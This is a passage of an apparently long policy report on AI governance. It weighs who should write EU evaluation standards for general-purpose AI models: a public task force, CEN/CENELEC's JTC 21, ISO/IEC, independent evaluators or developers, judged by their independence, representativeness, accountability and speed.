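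Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that a public task force could fail. It might not match industry salaries, and strict hiring rules could exclude the people who know most about advanced models. Bureaucracy and the need for consensus could make it too slow. They recommend good pay, flexible hiring and the freedom to design its own procedures, which would reduce these problems but also remove some of the checks on the task force.

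The task force could also do harm. If its standards created too much work, new evaluators might stay out of a field that already has too few, and existing ones might experiment less. Governments might also become complacent because a standard existed, even though it would be hard to tell whether the standard worked. Paskov and colleagues therefore mention other approaches that could supplement or replace the task force, such as regulating the harm that AI systems cause, making companies share more information, and paying people who discover new risks.

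### What has happened since 2024

Neither the Panel nor the Forum is known to have set up the task force, and both are only beginning their work. The Panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*), and the Forum held its second on 16 November (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). Uuk reports that the Forum elected one co-chair for commercial members and one for non-commercial members, and adopted its rules of procedure. Until then, it could hardly have run a sub-group that writes standards.

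The AI Office has begun to do part of the task force's job. At a workshop in July 2026, it showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators would need to understand the risk, be skilled in testing, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. In its October report on the workshop, the European Commission described these as current views that might change.

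The next workshop, planned for January 2027, is about evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks who could grade such evaluators and suggests a regulator such as the AI Office. It also asks how long a provider may delay publication and how a report should deal with material the provider has removed. AEF-1 and the evaluators' open letter already address these matters, but here a public authority would decide what to do with the answers.

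Companies that signed the Code of Practice have formed a similarly named body, the Signatory Taskforce, to help them apply the Code consistently. The AI Office chairs it. It is very different from the independent group that Paskov and colleagues proposed, because its members are the companies that have to follow the rules.

### The Code of Practice as a trial run

The Code itself is the closest Europe has come to the proposal. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The news site ActuIA counts 13 of them and more than 1,000 contributors, including model providers, small firms, academics and rights holders. Over nine months, the experts wrote several drafts and revised them in response to comments. Unlike the proposed task force, this group was temporary.

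The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code about systemic risk, with a statement in which the experts who led its drafting call that part the best framework of its kind in the world. Georgetown University's CSET, which did not write it, called it the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

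The chapter is the nearest thing the EU has to an evaluation standard, and it goes well beyond a general duty to test:

| Matter | What the chapter requires | What the provider still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | How many questions to ask and how to treat chance |
| Elicitation | Testers at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model | How skilled those people are |
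| Time | Enough to do the work; at least 20 business days suits most evaluations | When a test needs more or less |
| Testers | Technical skill and knowledge of the risk | Whom to employ |
| Reporting | Relevant results, the methods of scoring and elicitation, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | How to present them |
| Decision | Measurable levels of risk and a safety margin | Where the levels lie and how wide the margin is |

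The chapter names three of the four aims that Paskov and colleagues proposed. It doesn't name the fourth, portability, although it encourages companies to share methods and infrastructure. This overlap doesn't prove that the drafters took the aims from the paper.

The chapter gives some guidance to the provider whose model answered 119 of 198 questions correctly. The safety margin has to allow for uncertainty in the assessment, including the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. That would make it hard to justify a rule that triggers safeguards only when the whole 95% range lies above the pass mark. But the provider could still choose a margin of 2 points or 7, and with a pass mark of 65%, a score of 60% would call for safeguards only under the 7-point margin.

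During the drafting, the think tank Interface described compulsory outside assessment before release as arguably the most contentious measure. The final text requires it unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one the provider has already assessed, or the provider has looked for an outside evaluator and found none. In the second case, the provider must treat the lack of an outside opinion as an additional source of uncertainty.

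To qualify, an evaluator must have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, handle information securely, and promise to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. The chapter calls these evaluators "independent", but its criteria don't cover money or ownership. The AI Office's scoring system would cover both.

The chapter also requires providers to give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, to the models' written reasoning where it exists, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This limit would probably not have prevented Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment, because METR was studying the company's internal research rather than a released model.

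The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 organisations that had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. If any of these three provides a model with systemic risk in the EU, it can use its own method to meet Article 55, which makes its results harder to compare with the signatories'.

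The Commission's guidance in 2026 has dealt more with people than with test methods. Besides the evaluator requirements, it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on who inside a company should oversee, manage and check systemic risks. The report has a detailed checklist for these roles but no guidance on questions such as whether eight attempts at a biology task are enough.

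The drafters had expected the Commission to do more after they left. They asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office. They also wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They recommended copying the UK's institute, which sought out leading researchers in person, paid them more than usual and hired them quickly. Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July 2026, and they would have a lot to do even without writing standards.

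### Software and guidance from governments

Government institutes outside the EU have taken a more practical approach. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, publishes Inspect, free and open-source software for testing models. A test in Inspect has a set of questions, a procedure for getting answers from the model, and a scorer. Inspect logs each run, so a second evaluator can see the settings and repeat the test. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that other institutes offer similar tools.

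Inspect's default settings can influence what testers do, even though it doesn't impose a standard. By default, for example, it puts each question to the model once. A hurried tester might keep that setting and repeat the lapse Anthropic found in its 2024 review. Many of Inspect's scorers also report a standard error, but a person still has to decide whether a result calls for safeguards.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In January 2026 it released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and covers only benchmarks. Expert exercises, such as Anthropic's crop-defence test, need different rules.

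These publications suggest that a public body can be useful without controlling the whole field. European authors could borrow from both Inspect and the guide, since neither depends on American or British law.

### Sorting the tests

If different organisations are good at different things, looking for a single authority may be a mistake. Thurnherr and colleagues offer a method for dividing the work of building tests. They consider four arrangements: a government institute builds the test alone, builds it with hired experts, pays a third party to build it, or leaves it to the AI company.

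A government institute can protect secrets and has no product to sell, but its work is expensive and does little to help other test-builders grow. Joint work brings in specialists but requires more coordination. Grants to third parties encourage experiments and allow several groups to repeat each other's work, though officials have less control over quality. Companies have expertise but also a conflict of interest.

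The sorting has two steps. Officials first ask who is capable of building a test, then who among the capable is most suitable. The memo's abstract promises nine criteria for this, but the text numbers eight:

- **The risk:** the specialist knowledge needed, the secrecy of the information, the urgency, and how much the builder gains from preventing the harm.
- **The method:** the access to models needed, the cost, the technical skill, and how easily others can check that the test works.

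If only a company has the access and skill to build a test, its conflict of interest is a smaller problem when a public body could quickly discover that the test was bad. Anthropic's RNA test with Dyno Therapeutics is fairly easy to check because skilled people have taken it, and an inspector could compare their scores with the model's. A test that relies on employees' impressions of a model is much harder to check.

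Thurnherr and colleagues apply the method to three cases:

| What the test measures | What decides the matter | Who should build it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, when testers have deep access to it | Classified information, rare skills and severe harm | Government institutes and other public bodies |
| Whether a model helps people work towards bioweapons using unclassified information, in a human uplift study | Severe harm, but no secrets and little need for special access | Several third parties with public funding, and possibly companies |
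| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, when testers can only send queries and read the answers | Severe harm, with expertise both inside and outside government | Several third parties with public funding, and possibly companies |

The memo suggests that governments could require the tests that companies build and insist on tests that outsiders can verify. All three cases involve severe harm, so that alone is not enough to assign a test to the government. The first case differs because it combines secret information with deep access to the model.

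The method has no formula for weighing one criterion against another, so two officials could follow every step and reach different answers. For the uplift study, Thurnherr and colleagues write that decision-makers can choose according to how urgent they think the test is and how highly they rank the danger. The researchers do not claim to offer a detailed algorithm, and they warn that the answers will change as risks and testing methods develop.

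Thurnherr and colleagues also argue for involving several organisations on practical grounds, because governments may cut an institute's budget and an institute that built every important test would be a "single point of failure". They would therefore spend public money now on creating a market of third-party test builders, which the government could later supervise. They also suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers could build tests that need deep access and run them on behalf of others. For the EU, that could mean relying on British or American officials for some of its most sensitive evidence.

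### What nine industries do

The memo builds on *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares who audits what in accounting, securities, aviation, medical software, telecommunications devices, online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The online platform case is European and the others are American.

The researchers divided each audit into developing the methods and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging it. They then rated the industries on factors such as the potential harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of checking a company's claims. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where these ratings were high and a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies take part in every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect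 and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude from this that public bodies should be directly involved in testing AI models for critical risks when the tests require deep access or sensitive information. Private auditors could examine a company's management and most of its security, and run ordinary benchmarks, under public supervision. This division of work fits the three worked cases well, as expected, since Stein and two colleagues also contributed to the memo.

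The comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem. On a scale from 1 to 3, the factors average 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity and 1.43 for accounting. The average for advanced AI ranges from 1.7 to 2.86 because people disagree about how dangerous it is. Someone who accepts the low figure could use the same method to argue for much less public involvement.

Stein and colleagues also describe how industries divide the work, but do not measure how well each division performs. Public bodies are heavily involved in aviation, for instance, but that did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. A government that adopted another industry's division of work for AI could also repeat that industry's failures.

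They roughly estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people, and that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen. At a dozen per threat, the AI Office's 36 evaluation staff could work on three threats at once, but the Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

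### Whether the test-builder should write the standard

Neither work sets out to decide who should write evaluation standards, but both address closely related questions. Stein and colleagues include rules and standards in the "develop" stage of an audit, but for AI they expect that every type of auditor, including the companies, might take part in this stage. Their method is therefore much better for deciding who should collect and judge evidence than for deciding who should write the rules.

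Thurnherr and colleagues assign each test separately, but much of a standard has to apply to all tests. A government institute, a university group and an AI company might each build a test and write the rule for judging it. A model with the same score on all three tests could then need new safeguards under only one of the rules, simply because of how the work was divided.

The sorting method also seems to need a standard before it can work properly. Whether a company may build a test depends partly on whether others can verify it, and the memo notes that verification is easier when the test follows existing standards or best practice. That verification would be worth much less if the company had also written the standard.

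Thurnherr and colleagues expect formal standards to take a long time. Until the standards exist, public bodies could publish guidelines on which risks to test for, and say that the guidelines may later become compulsory. But Thurnherr and colleagues caution that third parties may stop trying other ideas if officials sound too sure of what they want.

The criteria can still help if one applies them to each part of a standard separately. Writing a rule on margins of error takes statistical expertise but no secret information or special access, and providers would benefit from a lenient one, so there is little reason to let companies write it. It is harder to decide who should set the minimum elicitation effort, because companies and evaluators know best what a serious effort involves, but companies gain from a low minimum and evaluators from a high one. A public body could take evidence from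 both and set the minimum. For tests that use classified information, a government institute might have to write some of the details in secret, while still following the public rules on uncertainty and reporting.

Somebody would have to make these parts fit together, which is roughly the job Paskov and colleagues had in mind for the task force. JTC 21 or the AI Office could also do it. Experience in the nine industries hints that public bodies could do the auditing first. In aviation, healthcare and nuclear cybersecurity, according to Stein and colleagues, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, which helped them write more standardised guidelines. Private auditors could then take over some of the work over time.

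## Which candidates have the legitimacy to set the rules

Whoever writes the standard will make choices that some people dislike, so companies, regulators and the public need a reason to accept them. That reason could be the candidate's independence, representativeness or accountability, and a candidate can have one without the others. A panel of professors with no ties to industry would be independent, but nobody would have chosen them to speak for the public. Most members of a committee with a seat for every interest would have something to gain from the outcome, so the committee would be representative but not independent.

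### What a lenient rule is worth

A developer has a large financial interest in how evaluation standards are worded. If a new model would earn €5 million a day and a draft standard would delay its release by four weeks for extra testing, the developer would lose about €140 million in sales (28 × €5 million). Its safety staff may sincerely want the tests, but they would have to argue for them against colleagues with revenue targets. A developer can also gain from a strict rule if it can meet the rule more cheaply than its rivals.

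Evaluators have less money at stake, and they would gain from stricter rules. If ten developers had to buy moderate audits instead of limited ones, they would pay evaluators at least $4 million to $7 million more each round, at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. That is little compared with €140 million, but a lot for a nonprofit.

Evaluators' dependence on developers, however, gives them a reason not to write demanding rules. A demanding rule on model access would bind the companies whose goodwill an evaluator needs for its next assessment. Anthropic made cuts to METR's October assessment and held job talks with one of METR's evaluators, though this doesn't prove that METR softened its conclusions. Donations can replace the developers' money, but evaluators would still need developers to grant them access to unreleased models.

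### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who disagree with their company about safety also take a risk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

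The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A company has good reason to protect secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate work with an evaluator. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR five weeks later, which suggests that it did not object to METR's involvement itself. But evaluators learn much of what they know from a developer's staff, who may say less if they think a conversation could get them fired. In their September open letter, evaluators ask developers not to punish unflattering findings, but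 that condition might not protect an employee who helped an evaluator reach them.

Even by OpenAI's own account, the company wrote the confidentiality policy, investigated the suspected breach and decided the penalty. Employees who write a company's evaluation rules are in a similar position. They may be honest and skilled, but their employer can overrule or dismiss them, so their rules cannot count as independent of the company.

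### Interests inside the standards committees

Companies would still be involved if a standards committee did the work. The most detailed public account of JTC 21's membership is *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. The group interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting and searched social media for committee members. It found four current employees of Microsoft, four of IBM, two of Amazon and at least one of Google. All four representatives of Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

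Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also signed the Code of Practice. If the Commission asked JTC 21 for a standard on evaluating GPAI models, their employees could help write the rules that would replace the Code.

Large companies also have an advantage when a committee starts a new document. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies with an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame". For GPAI evaluation, the leading developers already have detailed safety frameworks to submit. JTC 21 could reduce this advantage by starting from the Code's safety chapter instead of an empty page.

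However, the companies on JTC 21 do not all want the same thing. Its members include people from Philips, which makes medical devices, and DEKRA, which tests and certifies products. A device maker that builds on another firm's model would benefit if the developer had to test that model properly, and a certification firm might benefit from more testing. Such companies make it harder for model developers to control the text, though they also have a stake in what it requires.

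Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent, so other members cannot easily tell whether a consultant is giving a personal view or a client's. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office, but the report does not establish how common this is.

Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it badly needs. That is a good reason not to exclude those companies, but JTC 21 could still make its experts disclose their employers and clients. It could also let experts with conflicts of interest speak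 but not vote, as American heart specialists do for some clinical recommendations.

A public task force on the AI Act's Scientific Panel would start from a stronger position, because panel members must be independent of the industry. But independent experts can still come under pressure. While such experts were drafting the Code of Practice, campaigners accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken it, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the Code. The final text kept a contentious duty to use outside evaluators, with exemptions, but the pressure may have weakened other measures.

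### Two majorities in one committee

Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people who claimed online to be involved in JTC 21. It counted 54 from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Those four groups leave 29 people, or 20%. The group added the companies and consultancies together:

(54 + 24)/143 = 78/143 ≈ 55%

Universities and think tanks supplied 16% of the total, and civil society 9%.

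In March 2025, JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness surveyed the experts on matters such as nationality, gender and the interests they represented. According to the European Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an online platform that requires a login. The Commission's published reply to the Ombudsman does not include the number of respondents or each group's share.

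Both results could be accurate, partly because the label "independents" may include self-employed consultants. The table below counts the same 143 people in three ways, assuming that the other 29 all belong on the non-industry side.

| How the count treats consultants | Industry | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 count as industry | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
| Seven count as independents | 71 (49.7%) | 72 (50.3%) |
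| All 24 count as independents | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

If only seven consultants called themselves independent, the majority would change sides. That counts the other 29 people as independent too, which is generous because some of them might work for trade associations. Academics, civil society and all 24 consultants would come to 60 people, or 42%, and would need at least 12 of those 29 for a majority.

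The samples also differ, because Corporate Europe Observatory could find only people who mentioned the committee online. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says the full list had more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200, the group missed 57, and the industry share of the whole committee could be anywhere from 39% (78/200), if none of the 57 worked for a company or consultancy, to 68% (135/200), if all of them did. Consultants may be especially likely to mention their committee work online because it can attract clients, which would have raised the group's figure.

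A questionnaire has a similar problem if some groups answer it more often than others. Suppose the committee had 110 industry experts and 90 others. If 40% of the industry experts and 60% of the others replied, the task group would receive 44 industry answers and 54 others. Industry would then have 55% of the members but only about 45% of the answers.

The committee's membership may also have changed between the two counts. The Commission has funded civil society groups and smaller firms to take part, and has urged national authorities to join. In January 2025, it acknowledged that industry was still in the majority. By February 2026 it was citing the questionnaire, but in neither reply did it explain whether the membership had changed or had just been counted differently.

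Companies and consultancies probably supplied around half of the members, but this evidence does not support a precise figure. The questionnaire also does not refute the complaint that civil society has few seats, because a combined figure for four groups could exceed half even if civil society supplied only 9%. For GPAI models, a consultant with no corporate clients would make the committee more independent but would not represent the people at risk.

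### Votes, branches and drafting groups

Counting members is a poor measure of influence, because a company with branches in several EU countries can pay to join each country's standards body and ask to join its delegation. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries expressed very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. This is an anonymous anecdote, but a former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC described a similar situation.

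National voting on the finished draft gives some protection against this, because a working group cannot adopt a standard alone. But companies also sit on the national committees that decide how a country votes. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that 56% of experts in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands represent corporate interests. It also reports that people from Microsoft regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21. The three percentages come from the countries where the group could get data, so they may not be typical of all 34 members.

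Some groups that represent the public have considerable influence of their own. EU law provides for organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment to take part in European standard-setting. The Commission's average annual grants for all their standards work, including AI, are:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average annual grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
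| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group responsible for risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The total is about €4.2 million a year. Small Business Standards' working group produced EN 18286, the only AI Act standard the Commission has cited so far, so an organisation can have more influence than its number of members suggests. However, small firms that sell AI may want lighter rules than consumers do.

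Speeding up the work can reduce this influence. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical board asked JTC 21 to form small groups to finish six of its most delayed drafts. Only experts who were already active could join, and the full working groups would make final comments afterwards. According to ETUC, some JTC 21 experts raised concerns about the board's decisions, and the committee's chair prepared a plan to take them into account. A small group can write more efficiently, but the experts who attend most often may be those whose employers pay for their time.

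### ISO and the drafters of the Code

Nobody appears to have published a similar count of the people on SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee. The available figures for the standards bodies and the Code's drafters are therefore not equivalent:

| Group | People | What is known about their interests |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, online search | 143 | 55% from companies and consultancies |
| JTC 21, questionnaire | Not published | Less than half outside civil society, public authorities, academia and independents |
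| SC 42, April 2026 meeting | About 250 expected | Known by country, not by interest |
| Code of Practice, lead drafters | 13 | Appointed by the Commission as independent experts |
| Code of Practice, contributors | More than 1,000 | Companies, academics, rights holders and others, but no published shares |

The limited evidence suggests that the public has a weaker voice at SC 42 than at JTC 21. No one who writes ETUC's newsletter on inclusiveness could attend SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney, so ETUC reported on it from documents. The Commission acknowledges that the publicly funded organisations still have trouble contributing to international standards. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, SC 42's chair in January 2025 was a vice-president of Futurewei, Huawei's research arm. The chair's employer does not determine the result, though, because each country has one vote.

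Participation at the international level also matters for European standards, because a consumer group that takes part in JTC 21 may have little influence over a text that SC 42 has already written. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) suggests that the Commission could specify in each request whether Europeans should write the standard alone or with bodies such as ISO and IEC. That would give European consumer groups more influence where the public interest was greatest, but might lose some of the benefits of a common international method.

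A small group of independent drafters wrote the Code, with comments from a very large number of contributors. This let companies explain which rules would work without controlling the final wording. But campaigners argued that large companies had structural advantages in the process, according to Kroet. Contributors also had no vote, and the drafters decided which comments to accept. If a GPAI standard went through JTC 21, by contrast, national bodies could vote against the text.

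### When a private text becomes law

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made CEN and CENELEC's standards more than private documents. One case began when floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin youth centre because the crushed stone beneath it contained pyrite, a mineral that can cause swelling. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the stone's supplier, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone.

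In 2016, the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard formed part of EU law. Private experts had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it and published its reference, and it had legal effects. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho cites the ruling in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, her letter opening an inquiry into AI standards. According to the letter, the ruling requires the Commission to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

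For GPAI models, this would give judges the final say on what a harmonised standard means. Suppose a standard required "sufficient" elicitation, and a provider gave its model one attempt at each task. If the provider and the AI Office disagreed about whether one attempt was enough, a court could settle the meaning, and JTC 21 could overrule it only by changing the standard. AEF-1, the evaluators' checklist, has no comparable status in EU law.

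The second case was about access. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused because they were under copyright. In March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned both the refusal and an earlier judgment upholding it. The Court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024), because people should be able to read the rules that form part of the law.

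The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards once they become part of EU law, which in its view happens when it cites them in the Official Journal. By that reasoning, people have had a right to see EN 18286 since 14 October 2026. They could read the rule that providers must choose verifiable measures for their tests, but they could not find out which experts proposed it, whom those experts worked for or what alternatives they rejected.

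### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted that missing information, and in July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, the complaint was about the European Commission's supervision of them. The inquiry opened in September, and the Commission answered the Ombudsman's questions in February 2026.

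| What the complainant wanted | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| The experts' affiliations | It has no record of them, because the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert |
| Minutes and working documents | These are not part of EU law, and releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests |
| Rules like those for the Commission's expert groups | These would exclude AI providers and could affect CEN and CENELEC's business model |
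| A better balance of interests | Industry expertise is necessary, and the Commission already supports other groups |

The Commission's broader defence was that standardisation is a "private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". The Commission may check whether a standard follows the law, but if it does, the Commission may not interfere with the technical content. On this view, public control comes mainly at the start, when the Commission writes its request, and at the end, when it decides whether to cite the finished standard.

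The defence had changed by then. In January 2025, the European Commission had told the complainant that it was "not responsible for the content" or the way the standards bodies produced it. The Ombudsman thought this difficult to reconcile with recent case law. In its later reply, the Commission accepted that it had responsibilities before, during and after the drafting, and described what it did in practice:

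- Seven officials had registered as observers on JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance.
- In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of detail, scope and relationship to each other.
- CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months, including on how they had helped different groups take part.

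This is substantial supervision of the text, but less convincing supervision of the experts' interests, because the Commission could not see from the platform which companies they worked for. An official might notice that a clause was too vague to enforce but not know that five of its supporters had the same employer.

The commercial argument is also stronger for drafts than for minutes. National standards bodies sell finished standards, and someone with a nearly complete draft might not buy one. Access to the minutes of a meeting seems less likely to stop a company from buying the standard. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission's own expert groups are supposed to publish their agendas and minutes in a public register.

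The two sides disagreed about how far the 2024 judgment goes. The Commission argued that the public interest in finished standards did not extend to preparatory documents. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies.

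The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration (decision summarised in European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviewed standards before approving them, and she noted its work to involve civil society.

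In the announcement of 27 November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency in the bodies developing AI standards. In her decision, she encouraged the Commission to use the means it already had and made several suggestions. These do not bind the Commission, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory lost on its claim of maladministration but won official support for part of what it wanted.

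The inquiry also shows one advantage of a public task force. If the task force worked inside the EU's institutions, the Ombudsman could examine its conduct directly, and people could request its documents under EU access rules. The institutions could still refuse some requests, especially for secret test questions, but they would have to give a legal reason.

### Ranking the candidates

The candidates are ranked below for writing a GPAI evaluation standard for the EU, where 1 is best. The task force is ranked as part of the Scientific Panel because that is the more independent of the two locations Paskov and colleagues suggest. Its ranks are less certain than the others because it does not exist yet.

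| Candidate | Independence | Representation | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public task force | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| CEN and CENELEC | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| ISO and IEC | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Independent evaluators | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Developers | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Evaluators rank slightly ahead of CEN and CENELEC on independence. They depend on developers for access, but they don't sell the models, and AEF-1 requires them to report potential conflicts of interest. JTC 21 includes employees of model providers and consultants whose clients are unknown. CEN and CENELEC would rank higher if JTC 21 published affiliations and clients, and if most of the people working on a GPAI standard came from universities or companies that use models. The task force would lose first place if members of the Scientific Panel turned out to have undeclared contracts with developers.

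CEN and CENELEC are the most representative candidates, despite the disputed membership figures, because 34 countries have a vote and consumers, workers and small firms have funded places. SC 42 also gives countries a vote, and more of the world takes part, but public-interest groups find it harder to attend. Experts on the Scientific Panel would not represent anyone. An Advisory Forum task force would probably be more representative than the panel but less independent, because its members can include industry experts.

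To test this ranking, JTC 21 could publish its questionnaire results with the response rate, a definition of "independents" and separate figures for each group. SC 42 could collect the same data. A record of whose comments changed the text would be even better, because consumer groups might attend every meeting and still have no influence. If JTC 21 routinely rejected their comments while a public task force adopted them, the task force could deserve first place even without national votes.

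Surprisingly, developers rank above independent evaluators on accountability, because the Commission can reject a provider's own method under the AI Act and fine the provider, whereas no public authority can make the AI Evaluator Forum amend AEF-1. The ranking doesn't measure which group writes better rules, and a supervised accreditation system would probably reverse it. CEN and CENELEC's position depends on whether the Commission is willing to refuse to cite an inadequate standard. If the Court of Justice ruled that the public may see minutes and lists of participants, the gap between the two bodies and the task force would narrow.

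## How fast each candidate produces standards

CEN and CENELEC, the most representative candidates, took five years from setting up their AI committee to publishing its first standard for the AI Act. Anthropic, which writes its rules alone, revised its safety policy four times in 134 days.

| Candidate and document | Start of work | First usable text | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC: EN 18286 | Committee set up in June 2021, request in May 2023 | July 2026 | None so far |
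| ISO and IEC: ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42 first met in April 2018 | 2023 | None by July 2026 |
| ISO and IEC: TS 42119-8, on testing text systems | Announced in April 2026 | None yet | None |
| Experts appointed by the Commission: Code of Practice | Autumn 2024 | July 2025 | Drafters suggested a review about every two years |
| Independent evaluators: AEF-1 | Not public | December 2025 | No new edition known, but an open letter added conditions in September 2026 |
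| Developer: Anthropic's policy | Not public | 2023 | Rewritten in February 2026, then revised four times by 8 July |
| Public task force | Proposed in 2024 | None yet | Planned about every 12 months |

These documents differ a lot in size and effect. AEF-1 is a checklist, and Anthropic can change its policy without outside approval. EN 18286 and the Code are the fairest to compare, because both support the AI Act and had contributions from many interest groups. The Code took nine months, while EN 18286 took 38 months from the Commission's request to publication. The Code's lead drafters could settle the wording themselves, but JTC 21 had to reach consensus and then win a vote of national bodies.

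ISO and IEC have been no faster. ISO/IEC 42001 appeared more than four years after SC 42's first meeting, though the subcommittee was also writing other standards. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists 44 published SC 42 documents and 48 in development as of July 2026. ETUC reported in February that SC 42 had approved another project, ISO/IEC 26200, which will include methods for testing large language models but which providers can't use yet.

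Developers are therefore the fastest at revising, and probably at producing a first text too. Evaluators come next. The task force has no track record, but judging by the Code, a small group of appointed experts could finish a first text within a year.

### JTC 21's missed deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. In April 2025 the two bodies said the work would extend into 2026. They explained that they wanted the standards to reflect the state of the art and have the consensus of European interest groups (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and moved the deadline to August, which the bodies also missed, according to the European Parliament.

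In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group would finish six delayed drafts, and any draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC, if a draft skipped the vote, comments from the enquiry would be considered for the next version, which JTC 21 would start preparing immediately.

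Several committee members protested, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a client note from the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry was still open to every national member.

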